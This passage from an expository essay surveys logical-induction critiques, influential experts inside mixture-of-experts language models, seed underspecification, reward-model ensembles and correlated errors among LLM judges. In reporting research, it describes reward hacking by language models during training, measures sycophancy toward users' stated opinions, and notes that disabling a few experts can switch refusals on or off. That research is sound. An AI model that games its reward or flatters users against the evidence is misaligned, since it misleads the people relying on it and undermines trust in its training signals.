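Eisenstat wasn't sure how to interpret the two density theorems together. The limits of universal inductors seem to be everywhere by one standard and rare by another. But for any finite set of independent questions, the designer has almost complete freedom. People can reasonably disagree about whether that freedom is a fault in the logical induction criterion.

On one view, the criterion should leave these questions open. If the axioms can't settle the continuum hypothesis, a reasoner that learns only from proofs has no evidence for preferring a probability of 0.7 to 0.2. A criterion that required one of these numbers would need a basis other than proofs.

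Jessica Taylor, one of Garrabrant's co-authors on the original paper, made a similar point about quantities that depend on the inductor's own price for them. If the right price for something is defined as whatever price the inductor gives it, then every price is correct and no trader can profit by correcting it. Taylor said that different logical inductors will give different probabilities and that the criterion does not require any particular one.

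This defence is less convincing for independent sentences that have a right answer. For example, a computer program might run forever even though the axioms can't prove that it does. An answer to *Updating on the observations "ϕ(n) for all 0≤n≤N", the probability of ∀nϕ(n)* explains that a logical inductor can't distinguish the ordinary whole numbers from a larger system with extra "nonstandard" numbers. In some of the worlds that the axioms allow, the program stops after a nonstandard number of steps, so the inductor has to give some probability to the program stopping.

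Vice could set that probability at 0.9. The axioms would still refute the claim that the program stops within a million steps, or within a trillion, so the price of each such claim would approach zero. The inductor would end up 90% sure that the program eventually stops, but sure that it doesn't stop within any number of steps we could name. Its belief would be badly wrong, but no observation would expose the error. The criterion treats this case exactly like the continuum hypothesis.

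The main complaint in *Some criticisms of the Logical Induction paper* is about speed. The criterion guarantees that no efficient trader makes unlimited profits, but not that the market corrects any particular mistake within a useful time. At any point, only finitely many of the infinitely many traders have joined the market. The critic compares this to finding the root of an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order, which eventually gets as close as you like but is a terrible method.

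A defender in the same discussion agrees that the criterion is too weak by itself, but thinks it is a necessary step towards stronger results. The defender also suggests giving more weight to traders with shorter programs, since simple patterns are more likely to be useful. This might well improve early prices. But program length depends on the programming language, and the defender doesn't know whether different languages would produce similar inductors. The designer's choice of language could then matter for an independent sentence in much the same way as the choice of Vice's target.

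*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that the criterion is too strong in one respect. If prices never change, a trader can spend $1 on shares of one possible beginning of the string, sell them the next day for the same price, and move on to another, never risking more than $1. At least one of the 1,024 ten-bit beginnings costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar, so at some point the trader holds at least 1,024 shares of it. With longer beginnings, its possible winnings have no limit, so it exploits the market.

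The limit of a logical inductor is itself a fixed set of prices, so it fails the criterion even though the inductor's prices converge to it. According to the post, the criterion restricts how prices approach the limit, not the limit itself. That is a little too strong, since non-dogmatism and the Occam bounds do restrict the limit. But it helps explain how the criterion can be demanding and still allow almost any answer to a given independent question.

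Garrabrant's post *Universal Inductors* leaves open how far two limits can differ over all questions at once. The question is whether, for any two universal inductors, there is a positive number ε such that the first always gives a finite beginning of the string more than ε times the probability that the second gives it. If so, two designers could still choose 0.7 and 0.2 for the same sentence, but their inductors' probabilities for any finite beginning, however long, could differ by no more than a fixed factor.

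## Dominant experts inside mixture-of-experts networks

The mixtures, markets and logical inductors discussed so far all combine probabilities. A mixture-of-experts network instead combines long lists of numbers, which the rest of the network must process to produce an answer. A component can therefore have a large weight, or even be essential, without favouring any particular answer. Many large language models have this design, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mixtral, so researchers can remove one component from a working system and measure what changes.

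### How the router chooses experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vector passes through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a step that processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the second step usually consists of many small neural networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

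The router gives every expert a score that depends on the token's vector, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities, a rule known as top-k selection. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 give probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. If k is 2, only the first two experts run. Many models rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, so the layer's output is

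0.73 × first expert's vector + 0.27 × second expert's vector.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 |

A shared expert runs on every token, whatever the router's scores. Designers add shared experts to hold widely useful knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise. A shared expert has its weight by design, whereas routed experts gain theirs during training.

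An expert that processes more tokens also gets more training, which can make the router choose it even more often. Without some correction, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) explain in *RouterInterp*, models tend to end up using only a few of their experts. Developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use during training. A common version is

number of experts × sum over all experts of (share of tokens × average router probability).

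With four experts used equally, the penalty is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. The penalty depends on how often the router uses each expert, not on how much that expert's output matters.

### Why routing weight is not a vote

In a linear pool, a component with a weight of 0.1 can move the result by at most 0.1, because its output must be a probability. An expert outputs a vector, which can be almost any length. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that an expert with a large routing weight may output a vector close to zero and so contribute almost nothing. They measure an expert's contribution by multiplying its routing weight by the length of its output vector.

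The direction of the vector matters too. The network's final step converts the last token's vector into a score for each possible next token. Because the layers only add to this vector, researchers can estimate how much each expert directly adds to a given score.

Suppose a layer gives expert A a weight of 0.9 and expert B a weight of 0.1. A's output would raise the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 0.5, and B's would lower it by 20. Their combined effect is

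0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.55.

If nothing else affected the answer, the model would give "yes" a probability of 0.18 with B and 0.61 without it. B therefore lowers the probability by 0.43 with a tenth of the weight.

An expert's direct effect on the output works like a logarithmic pool, in which the parts' scores add up. But its vector also has an indirect effect that no simple pooling rule describes, because it becomes part of the input to every later layer, where other components may amplify or cancel it.

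Within a single layer, one expert may nearly determine the output. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the top-weighted expert's output often closely matches the combined output of all the selected experts. However, the router can select a different expert for the next token, and the other layers have their own experts.

### Three experts out of 6,144

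The most striking evidence that a few experts matter more than the rest comes from *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies "massive activations", a few numbers in a token's vector that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In every model examined, they came from a handful of experts, which the paper calls Super Experts.

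An expert counts as a Super Expert if it is in a layer where massive activations form and its largest output value is both in the top 0.5% for the whole model and more than a tenth of the model's maximum. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three Super Experts among its 6,144 experts, one in each of three early layers. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, while the next-highest expert's is 63.5. Mixtral-8x7B has one Super Expert among 256. The same experts met the definition on several kinds of text, and both before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

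Su and colleagues then had the models skip these experts whenever the router chose them. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B without its reasoning mode | Average score on nine benchmarks | Score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| All experts | 70.2 | 89.6 |
| Without 3 Super Experts | 55.0 | 42.4 |
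| Without 3 random experts | 70.4 | 89.8 |
| Without 3 random experts from the same layers | 70.2 | 89.6 |

The damage was much worse for models that reason at length before answering. Removing 10 of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts reduced its average score on five difficult benchmarks from 75.6 to 1.8, while removing 10 random experts left it at 75.5. Qwen3-30B-A3B in its reasoning mode dropped from 69.4 to 4.0.

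DeepSeek-R1 could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.3 to 5.2, while Qwen3's rose from 8.7 to 59.9. But Su and colleagues found that nearly all of the reasoning models' answers to maths problems repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. A modest error at each token may be enough to derail an answer thousands of tokens long.

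In the attention step, each token divides a total attention of 1 among itself and the tokens before it. In most models, a large share goes to the first token, even if that token has little meaning. This token, called an attention sink, probably absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

In Qwen3, the router gives the first token exceptionally high scores for the Super Experts. Their outputs add massive activations to that token's vector, which make later attention steps focus on the token. Removing the Super Experts reduced attention to the first token by about 90%. This affected every later token, because they had all relied on the first token as an attention sink.

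The first token can't receive information from the text after it, so a Super Expert's output for that token is the same whatever question follows and can't depend on the right answer. Consistent with this, removing these experts left the models unable to finish an answer instead of changing their answers. The models need Super Experts to work, but nothing in these experiments suggests that Super Experts dictate answers.

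Load balancing evidently doesn't prevent this dependence. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that Super Experts appear in models trained with load-balancing losses. An expert can receive a typical share of tokens and still have a very large effect on one of them.

There may be other ways to avoid this dependence. According to the survey, the developers of the LongCat-Flash model added training losses that discourage attention sinks and massive activations. The survey also describes Softpick, a different attention formula that removes both without making the model less capable. So Super Experts may be indispensable only to networks that learned to rely on them.

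### Standing Committees

While Su and colleagues looked for experts with extreme outputs, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts with a large share of the routing weight. They ran three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains such as physics, law and the humanities. If experts specialised by subject, the router would give high weight to different experts in each domain.

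Their main measure is the expert contribution index, the average routing weight an expert receives on questions from a domain. They then calculate a Gini coefficient for each layer, the measure economists use for income inequality. If cᵢ is the average index of expert i and there are E experts,

Gini = (sum of |cᵢ − cⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2E × sum of all cᵢ).

A value of 0 means all experts have equal weight, and a value near 1 means a few have almost all the weight. Values for the layers of the three models ranged from 0.88 to 0.96.

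These numbers look extreme largely because of top-k selection. If the same k of the E experts always shared all the weight equally, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − k/E.

| Model | Gini if the same k experts shared the weight equally | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The measured values are therefore good evidence that the router keeps choosing the same experts, but not that one or two of those experts dominate the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger pools of experts increase concentration, since Qwen3 has the highest figure. Choosing 8 experts from 128 instead of 64 would raise the figure by about as much as Qwen3's exceeds the others.

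A more direct result is the share of routing weight that goes to what they call a Standing Committee. An expert qualifies for a layer's committee if it is among the top k in more than 80% of the domains. The committee consists of the qualifying experts that best combine a high average rank with a stable one across domains. In the layers they highlight, committees had two to five members. A committee of four in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received 70.5% of the routing weight, about 36 times as much per expert as the layer's other experts. A committee of two in one layer of OLMoE received 29.7%.

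A committee formed among DeepSeek's routed experts even though the model also has two shared experts, which are supposed to leave the routed experts free to specialise. In OLMoE and Qwen3, committee members tended to process words like "what", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms went to many different experts.

These committees may be less general than they seem, because Wang and colleagues normally recorded routing weights only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words, so the committee may partly consist of the experts that process those words. The researchers also ran a supplementary analysis on web text, where endings presumably vary more.

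Usage across all tokens can be much more even. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports Gini coefficients for expert use over ordinary text in a small model of 0.56 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last. This doesn't contradict the committee result, because the model and the measure both differ. A few experts can dominate on one kind of token without dominating on every kind, which may be how committees coexist with load balancing.

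Committee membership also depends partly on k, which designers choose. When Wang and colleagues lowered OLMoE's k from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members remained in the new committees, and only 17% remained when k was 4.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the committees matter. Working one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they blocked a committee, let the router redistribute its weight, and gave the model MMLU questions.

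| Layer with its committee blocked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The drop is large, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare it with the effect of blocking random experts, or other experts that the router uses equally often. Blocking any group that carries most of a layer's weight would force the layer to rely on experts that the router had rated much lower, so we can't tell whether the drop came from something special about the committee's members or only from how heavily the router used them.

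With layer 26's committee blocked, the model was right on about 5% of the questions it answered, which is odd because random guessing among four options would get 25%. Some of the responses marked wrong may have been malformed text rather than wrong choices. If so, the test mostly shows that the model stopped working properly, as it did without its Super Experts.

The two studies nevertheless seem to have found different experts. Qwen3's Super Experts are number 92 in layer 2 and number 82 in layer 3, while its layer 3 committee consists of numbers 38, 40, 80 and 93. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's Super Experts aren't in the committee listed for its layer 3 either. This makes sense because Super Experts mainly affect the first token, while the committees come from routing at the last one. It also shows that routing weight alone would be a misleading way to identify the most important expert.

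### One expert, many small jobs

The heavily used experts in a Standing Committee may be generalists that handle the same core task in every subject, or each may do many unrelated things, a possibility that *RouterInterp* raises. Any layer has far more topics and patterns to handle than it has experts, so each expert has to cover several. Lasy and colleagues ask whether those several are related.

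Sparse autoencoders break down a network's internal activity into features that each ideally correspond to one recognisable pattern. One study used them to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted these into about 50 groups by meaning. A true specialist's features would all be in one group, while features picked at random would be spread over about 16.6. The actual averages were 10.8 groups for OLMoE and 11.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so each expert's features share some themes but are closer to a random collection than to a single subject. For example, one expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

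Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for this. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing may also contribute, because when a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to send each subject to many experts to spread the load evenly. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contain about four million tokens and so probably cover a wide range of subjects.

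Herbst and colleagues give a tidier account, describing experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX or completing the names of Iranian provinces and districts. They had one language model write a one-sentence description of each expert from the passages where that expert contributed most, and another use the descriptions to judge new passages. Most experts scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

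Lasy and colleagues ran a similar test with longer descriptions based on 45 features per expert, which scored only 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. But their *RouterInterp* test was harder because only 15% of its passages were positive examples, compared with half in the earlier test. Always answering "active" would have scored 0.26 on the *RouterInterp* test and 0.67 on the earlier one. When Lasy and colleagues ran the earlier method on their own test, it scored 0.38 and 0.31.

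The two accounts may be largely compatible. Passages where an expert contributes most tend to show its main function, while a broader sample also shows its many smaller ones. Either way, it is hard to think of an expert as having an opinion. An expert that has much of the weight in both law and physics could be doing something different in each, and changing it for one subject might affect several others.

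### Changing an expert to change the output

Some experts affect particular content. The clearest demonstrations come from Ternovtsii and Bilak's small model, which has 8 layers of 1,024 very simple experts. Each expert responds to one direction in the token's vector and writes in another, so researchers can list the words whose scores it raises. About 15% of the experts had a single clear theme, such as words for time or European capitals.

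When Ternovtsii and Bilak removed one expert, the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. They also blocked four experts with known themes, using prompts related to each theme. Blocking the time expert reduced the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking the geography expert reduced the probability of geographical words by 23.2%. Blocking the number and linking-word experts made almost no difference because the router rarely selected them for those prompts.

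Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak comparison. The model uses about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a randomly chosen expert would usually have been idle anyway. Blocking another expert that the router had chosen for the same prompt would be more informative.

A better test was to rewrite the geography expert's output while leaving the router unchanged. This reduced the probability of geographical words by 45.8% on related prompts and changed nothing on unrelated ones. The expert makes certain words more likely but doesn't dictate them, since more than half of their probability remained. These results may not carry over to large models, whose experts are far more complex. Ternovtsii and Bilak's model has about 80 million parameters, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has hundreds of times more.

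In larger models, Hu and colleagues looked for "driver experts", whose routing scores have the greatest effect on the output. To find them, they adjusted an expert's score slightly and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They then multiplied the driver experts' scores by a factor below one, such as 0.8, and tested the models again.

| Accuracy before and after lowering driver experts' scores | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen-MoE |
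|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in dialogue | 51.4% → 43.1% | 60.8% → 51.5% | 61.3% → 50.3% |
| School maths | 80.1% → 75.2% | 84.6% → 75.8% | 81.2% → 75.0% |
| MMLU | 63.2% → 62.5% | 47.6% → 47.0% | 60.1% → 59.1% |

Raising the scores improved accuracy on all three tasks. Accuracy on knowledge questions changed least, perhaps because more experts share that work. One problem is that, in all three models, maths accuracy after raising the driver experts' scores is identical, to four decimal places, to maths accuracy after raising those of a separately defined set of "domain experts". Hu and colleagues also report no comparison with random experts, and they acknowledge that their measure of influence isn't a complete causal one. The changes in accuracy suggest that these experts matter for the tasks, but don't show which answers they make more likely.

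Herbst and colleagues checked whether experts promote the words that their descriptions predict. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert that completes idioms should raise the score of "room" when the model processes the second "the". They tested 30 experts from OLMoE with 20 such sentences each. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to the predicted word. OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so a top-eight rank shows little more than that the router chose that expert. The cases where it ranked first are stronger evidence. But the researchers only estimated each expert's direct contribution and didn't remove the expert, so other components might have produced the same word without it.

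Larger groups of experts can change how a model works through a problem. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) labelled the sentences in models' reasoning by function, such as planning, calculating or checking, and found the experts that the router chose more often for each. They then blocked sets of experts associated with planning, up to about 200 at a time. Across four models and four benchmarks, the models wrote a median of 30.4% less text, and accuracy never dropped by more than half a percentage point. As a control, they blocked equally large random sets, which made the text longer in 14 of 16 cases.

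Most of the saving came after the model had reached an answer. At 314 such points, the researchers had one model continue its reasoning with and without the planning experts. With them, its next plan was as likely to start a new line of thought as to finish. Without them, 68 plans moved towards finishing and 11 started something new. The experts therefore strongly influenced whether the model kept checking its work, but usually had little effect on its answer.

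Safety behaviour may be similarly easy to change. *RouterInterp* cites work by Fayyaz and others in which disabling a small set of experts could reliably switch a model's refusals on or off. Lasy and colleagues point out that such results show an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not that it does nothing else.

### A shift in belief that rerouting doesn't remove

The study that comes closest to measuring an expert's influence on beliefs is about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a statement of the user's opinion. They measured the "belief push" as

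(agreeing answer's score − disagreeing answer's score, with the opinion) − (the same difference without it).

If the agreeing answer is 1.5 points ahead when the user gives an opinion and 0.5 points behind when they don't, the belief push is 2. A model that would have given the agreeing answer anyway has a push of about zero, so this measure separates sycophancy from ordinary agreement.

To find the source of the push, Hassani and colleagues swapped the internal activity of individual components between the two versions of a question. A component counted as a source if removing its response to the opinion reduced the push and inserting that response created one. They identified five experts and 8 attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) in OLMoE, and six experts and 13 attention heads in Granite, an IBM model. In Qwen1.5-MoE they found ten attention heads but no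 individual experts.

They then tried to remove the push in several ways. One was to make the router less likely to choose experts associated with the opinion. The others left the router alone and changed the components' outputs. In "conditional subtraction", the researchers first found the direction d in which a component's output typically moves when the user states an opinion. With d scaled to length 1, the edit is

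new output = output − c × (output · d) × d,

where c sets the strength. An output with no trace of the opinion stays the same, and an output with a strong trace changes a lot. They also trained a "gate" that learned when to make the correction.

| Share of the belief push removed | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing which experts the router chooses | 39% | 23% | 41% |
| Subtracting a fixed amount from outputs | 42% | 31% | 38% |
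| Conditional subtraction | 77% | 87% | 60% |
| Learned gate | 90% | 63% | 32% |

Rerouting also reduced the models' GSM8K scores to 68–85% of their original level, while conditional subtraction kept them at 92% or more. Hassani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends more on what the components compute than on which experts the router selects.

The evidence mostly supports this. However, the output edits also covered attention heads, which rerouting can't change directly, so the comparison isn't purely between choosing experts and changing what they do. On Granite, the learned gate removed less of the push than rerouting did. Hassani and colleagues also tested only the moment when a model picks a multiple-choice option, so the result may not hold for longer answers.

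The search's failure to find individual experts behind the effect in Qwen1.5-MoE is also less informative than it seems. The search compared which routed experts were active with and without the opinion, so it couldn't detect a contribution from the model's shared experts, which are always active by design. They could account for part of the opinion's effect.

Even where the search worked, no single expert was responsible. Several experts and attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, each shifted the answer towards the user's opinion.

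### Questions that training left unsettled

None of these studies tested whether one expert determines the answer to a question that training left unsettled. Most used benchmarks with an answer key, and Ternovtsii and Bilak measured the probabilities of words in ordinary text. The belief push would be a suitable measure because it doesn't require a correct answer, but Hassani and colleagues didn't separate questions that training had settled from those it hadn't.

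None of the studies tested for dictation either. They changed or removed some experts and left the rest alone, which can show that an expert is indispensable or shifts the answer, but not that it determines the answer regardless of what the other experts output.

An expert's influence could be less reliable on unsettled questions. Training tends to correct an expert that pulls the model towards wrong answers, but on an unsettled question the expert's effect is a by-product of what it learned for other tasks. An expert that covers programming instructions and spices might respond to an unfamiliar input for a reason unrelated to either. Its influence would then be as arbitrary as the influence a high-scoring hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has on a question unrelated to its record.

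However, one ordinary expert could not easily determine an answer alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and uses eight experts in each, so every token passes through 384 experts as well as all the attention steps. A single expert would need an exceptionally large output, or other components that depend on it.

Super Experts have both, but their main output comes before the model has read the question. That output could still act as a constant bias, tilting the answers to many different questions in the same direction. Removing the Super Experts can't reveal such a bias because it disables the network. A small change to their output might reveal it, if the network still worked and its answers to unsettled questions shifted.

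## Ensembles and panels of separate models

Some ensembles combine complete models that could each answer a question alone, unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts network, which train together and are of little use outside it. Developers average the complete models' scores, count their votes, or have one model read the others' answers and write a verdict.

A designer who has test results for every model can reasonably give more weight to the better ones when the questions are like those in the test. For other kinds of question, a good test score is a surprisingly weak reason to trust one model over another.

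### Equal scores, different models

The main reason is underspecification, which means that a training procedure can produce many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. The idea in this form comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting values.

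| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet, with objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models had similar scores on ObjectNet, but pairs of models gave different answers for an average of 51% of the images, compared with 16% for ordinary images. A model's accuracy on ordinary images also did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

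The training images were compatible with several habits, and the seed determined which one each model learned, so the 50 models did not all fail in the same way. Weights based on ordinary test accuracy would be almost equal for these models. A designer who used only the top scorer would be relying on it for pixelated images because it was a fraction of a point more accurate on ordinary ones.

The same thing happens in medicine. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each combination of a medical imaging task and a network design, again changing only the random starting values. In the main experiment, all but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet the share of cases on which the 50 models did not all agree, so that the diagnosis could depend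 on the starting values, ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood cell images to 50% for one set of breast ultrasounds.

A model's good results on one test set sometimes carry over to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how well models trained with different random seeds withstood small changes to their input images, using two test sets for each task. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for pictures of frost on Mars. A designer with only one test set wouldn't know whether its results would carry over.

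The example closest to an unsettled question comes from grammar. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small language models learned to turn English statements into questions. For "the dog has barked", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "the dog that can swim has barked", where the first rule produces "can the dog that swim has barked?". When the training examples fitted both rules, models that differed only in their seed tended to score either 0% or 100% on sentences for which the rules give different questions.

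Suppose an ensemble contains one model of each kind. The ensemble fits the ambiguous examples equally well however it weights the two models. If both models are certain and the ensemble outputs the most probable answer, a model with a weight of 0.51 determines the answer to every new question of this kind.

Larger models may depend less on the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. This makes the choice between larger models less arbitrary, but models that behave alike can also make the same mistakes.

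### Ensembles of reward models

Shared mistakes are especially harmful in reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses, where people have picked the better response in each pair. They then train the language model to get high scores. The language model may find outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

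An ensemble seems like a good defence, because an output that fools one reward model may not fool the others. But the usual training method makes some ways of combining their scores unsafe. It models the probability that people prefer response A to response B as

σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ converts log odds into a probability. Only the difference matters, so a reward model could score every response to a prompt 10 points lower and fit the data just as well. If the ensemble took the lowest score, this model would dictate every result for that prompt by accident. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid the problem with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

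Researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The largest ones agreed with human preferences between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time.

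Reward models from the same pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same outputs. Ensembles of five therefore worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs, though ensembles from one run still beat a single reward model.

The rule for combining the scores also matters. Suppose four reward models give an output 2 points and the fifth gives it −3.

| Rule | Combined score |
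|---|---|
| Average | 1 |
| Average minus the standard deviation | −1 |
| Lowest score | −3 |

Taking the lowest score gives every member a veto, as in the logarithmic pool, but only against high scores. One member can block an output that the other four score highly, but can't get an output accepted if they score it low. This protects against an error that four members share, but it also lets one faulty member block good outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the rule and found it worse overall than averaging, taking the median or subtracting the standard deviation.

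No such rule helps if all five members give a bad output 2 points. In these experiments, language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained for summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. The ensembles didn't prevent any of this because all their members scored outputs similarly.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for averages. As the number of reward models grows, the trained language model approaches the best possible one if their average score is correct. If the reward models share a bias, it approaches the model that best satisfies the biased average, so a larger ensemble makes the result more predictable without correcting the bias.

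A panel that includes models from different developers can still reward wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on maths problems with four evaluators, the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward was the average log probability that they gave to "yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. An evaluator that gave "yes" a probability near zero would have pulled this average down sharply, so probably none of them did so for the bad solutions. Because the model in training was one of the four, the experiment doesn't test outside evaluators alone.

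Giving more weight to the most accurate reward models may not help much either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the most accurate reward model didn't always produce the best language model, and that the best reward model depended on which language model it was training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, similarly describes good accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for training.

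### How equal votes can form one bloc

Suppose nine models each have one vote, and five of them always give the same answer because they share a base model. Each has 11% of the weight, but together the five decide every majority vote, so they dictate the result as a single component would. In a linear pool, they would have a combined weight of 0.56, but the other four could still move the result by up to 0.44.

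A smaller bloc can have nearly as much power on an unsettled question. Suppose the models outside the bloc answer "yes" or "no" like independent, fair coin flips.

| Models in the bloc, out of nine | Chance that the majority vote matches the bloc |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 5 | 100% |

Four models that always agree match the outcome of the vote in 31 cases out of 32, since they lose only if all five others vote the other way. A bloc with no influence would match it 50% of the time.

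Real models usually overlap only in part. A standard formula converts that overlap into a number of effective votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of r,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The formula behind this estimate gives a limit of about 2.6, however many similarly correlated models are added.

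The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, while Kohli estimates that independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, their answer was wrong roughly 9% of the time.

Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings. This makes the result more relevant to unsettled questions, because it shows that models tend to share such readings.

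The best single model scored 71.8%, so the vote added almost nothing. On two related datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points, which seems to favour giving one model all the weight. However, the best model was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, even though the task was the same. A designer who made Qwen3-32B the sole judge because of the first result would not have had the best model for the second dataset.

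Other tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three models amount to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of the correlation may come from unforeseeable events, although the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for correlations between people's errors.

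It isn't always obvious which models form a bloc. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so a designer who picks only the most accurate models may get a less diverse panel.

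### When different developers are not enough

Choosing models from different developers does reduce the correlation between their errors. But Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may not prevent many shared mistakes. If two models each accept a share p of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

share of false claims that both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

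If p is 0.25, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the shared error from 13% to 11%. Keeping r at 0.36 but reducing p to 0.20 lowers it to just under 10%. A modest improvement in accuracy can reduce the shared error more than a sizeable improvement in diversity, because the p² term remains even when the errors are independent.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

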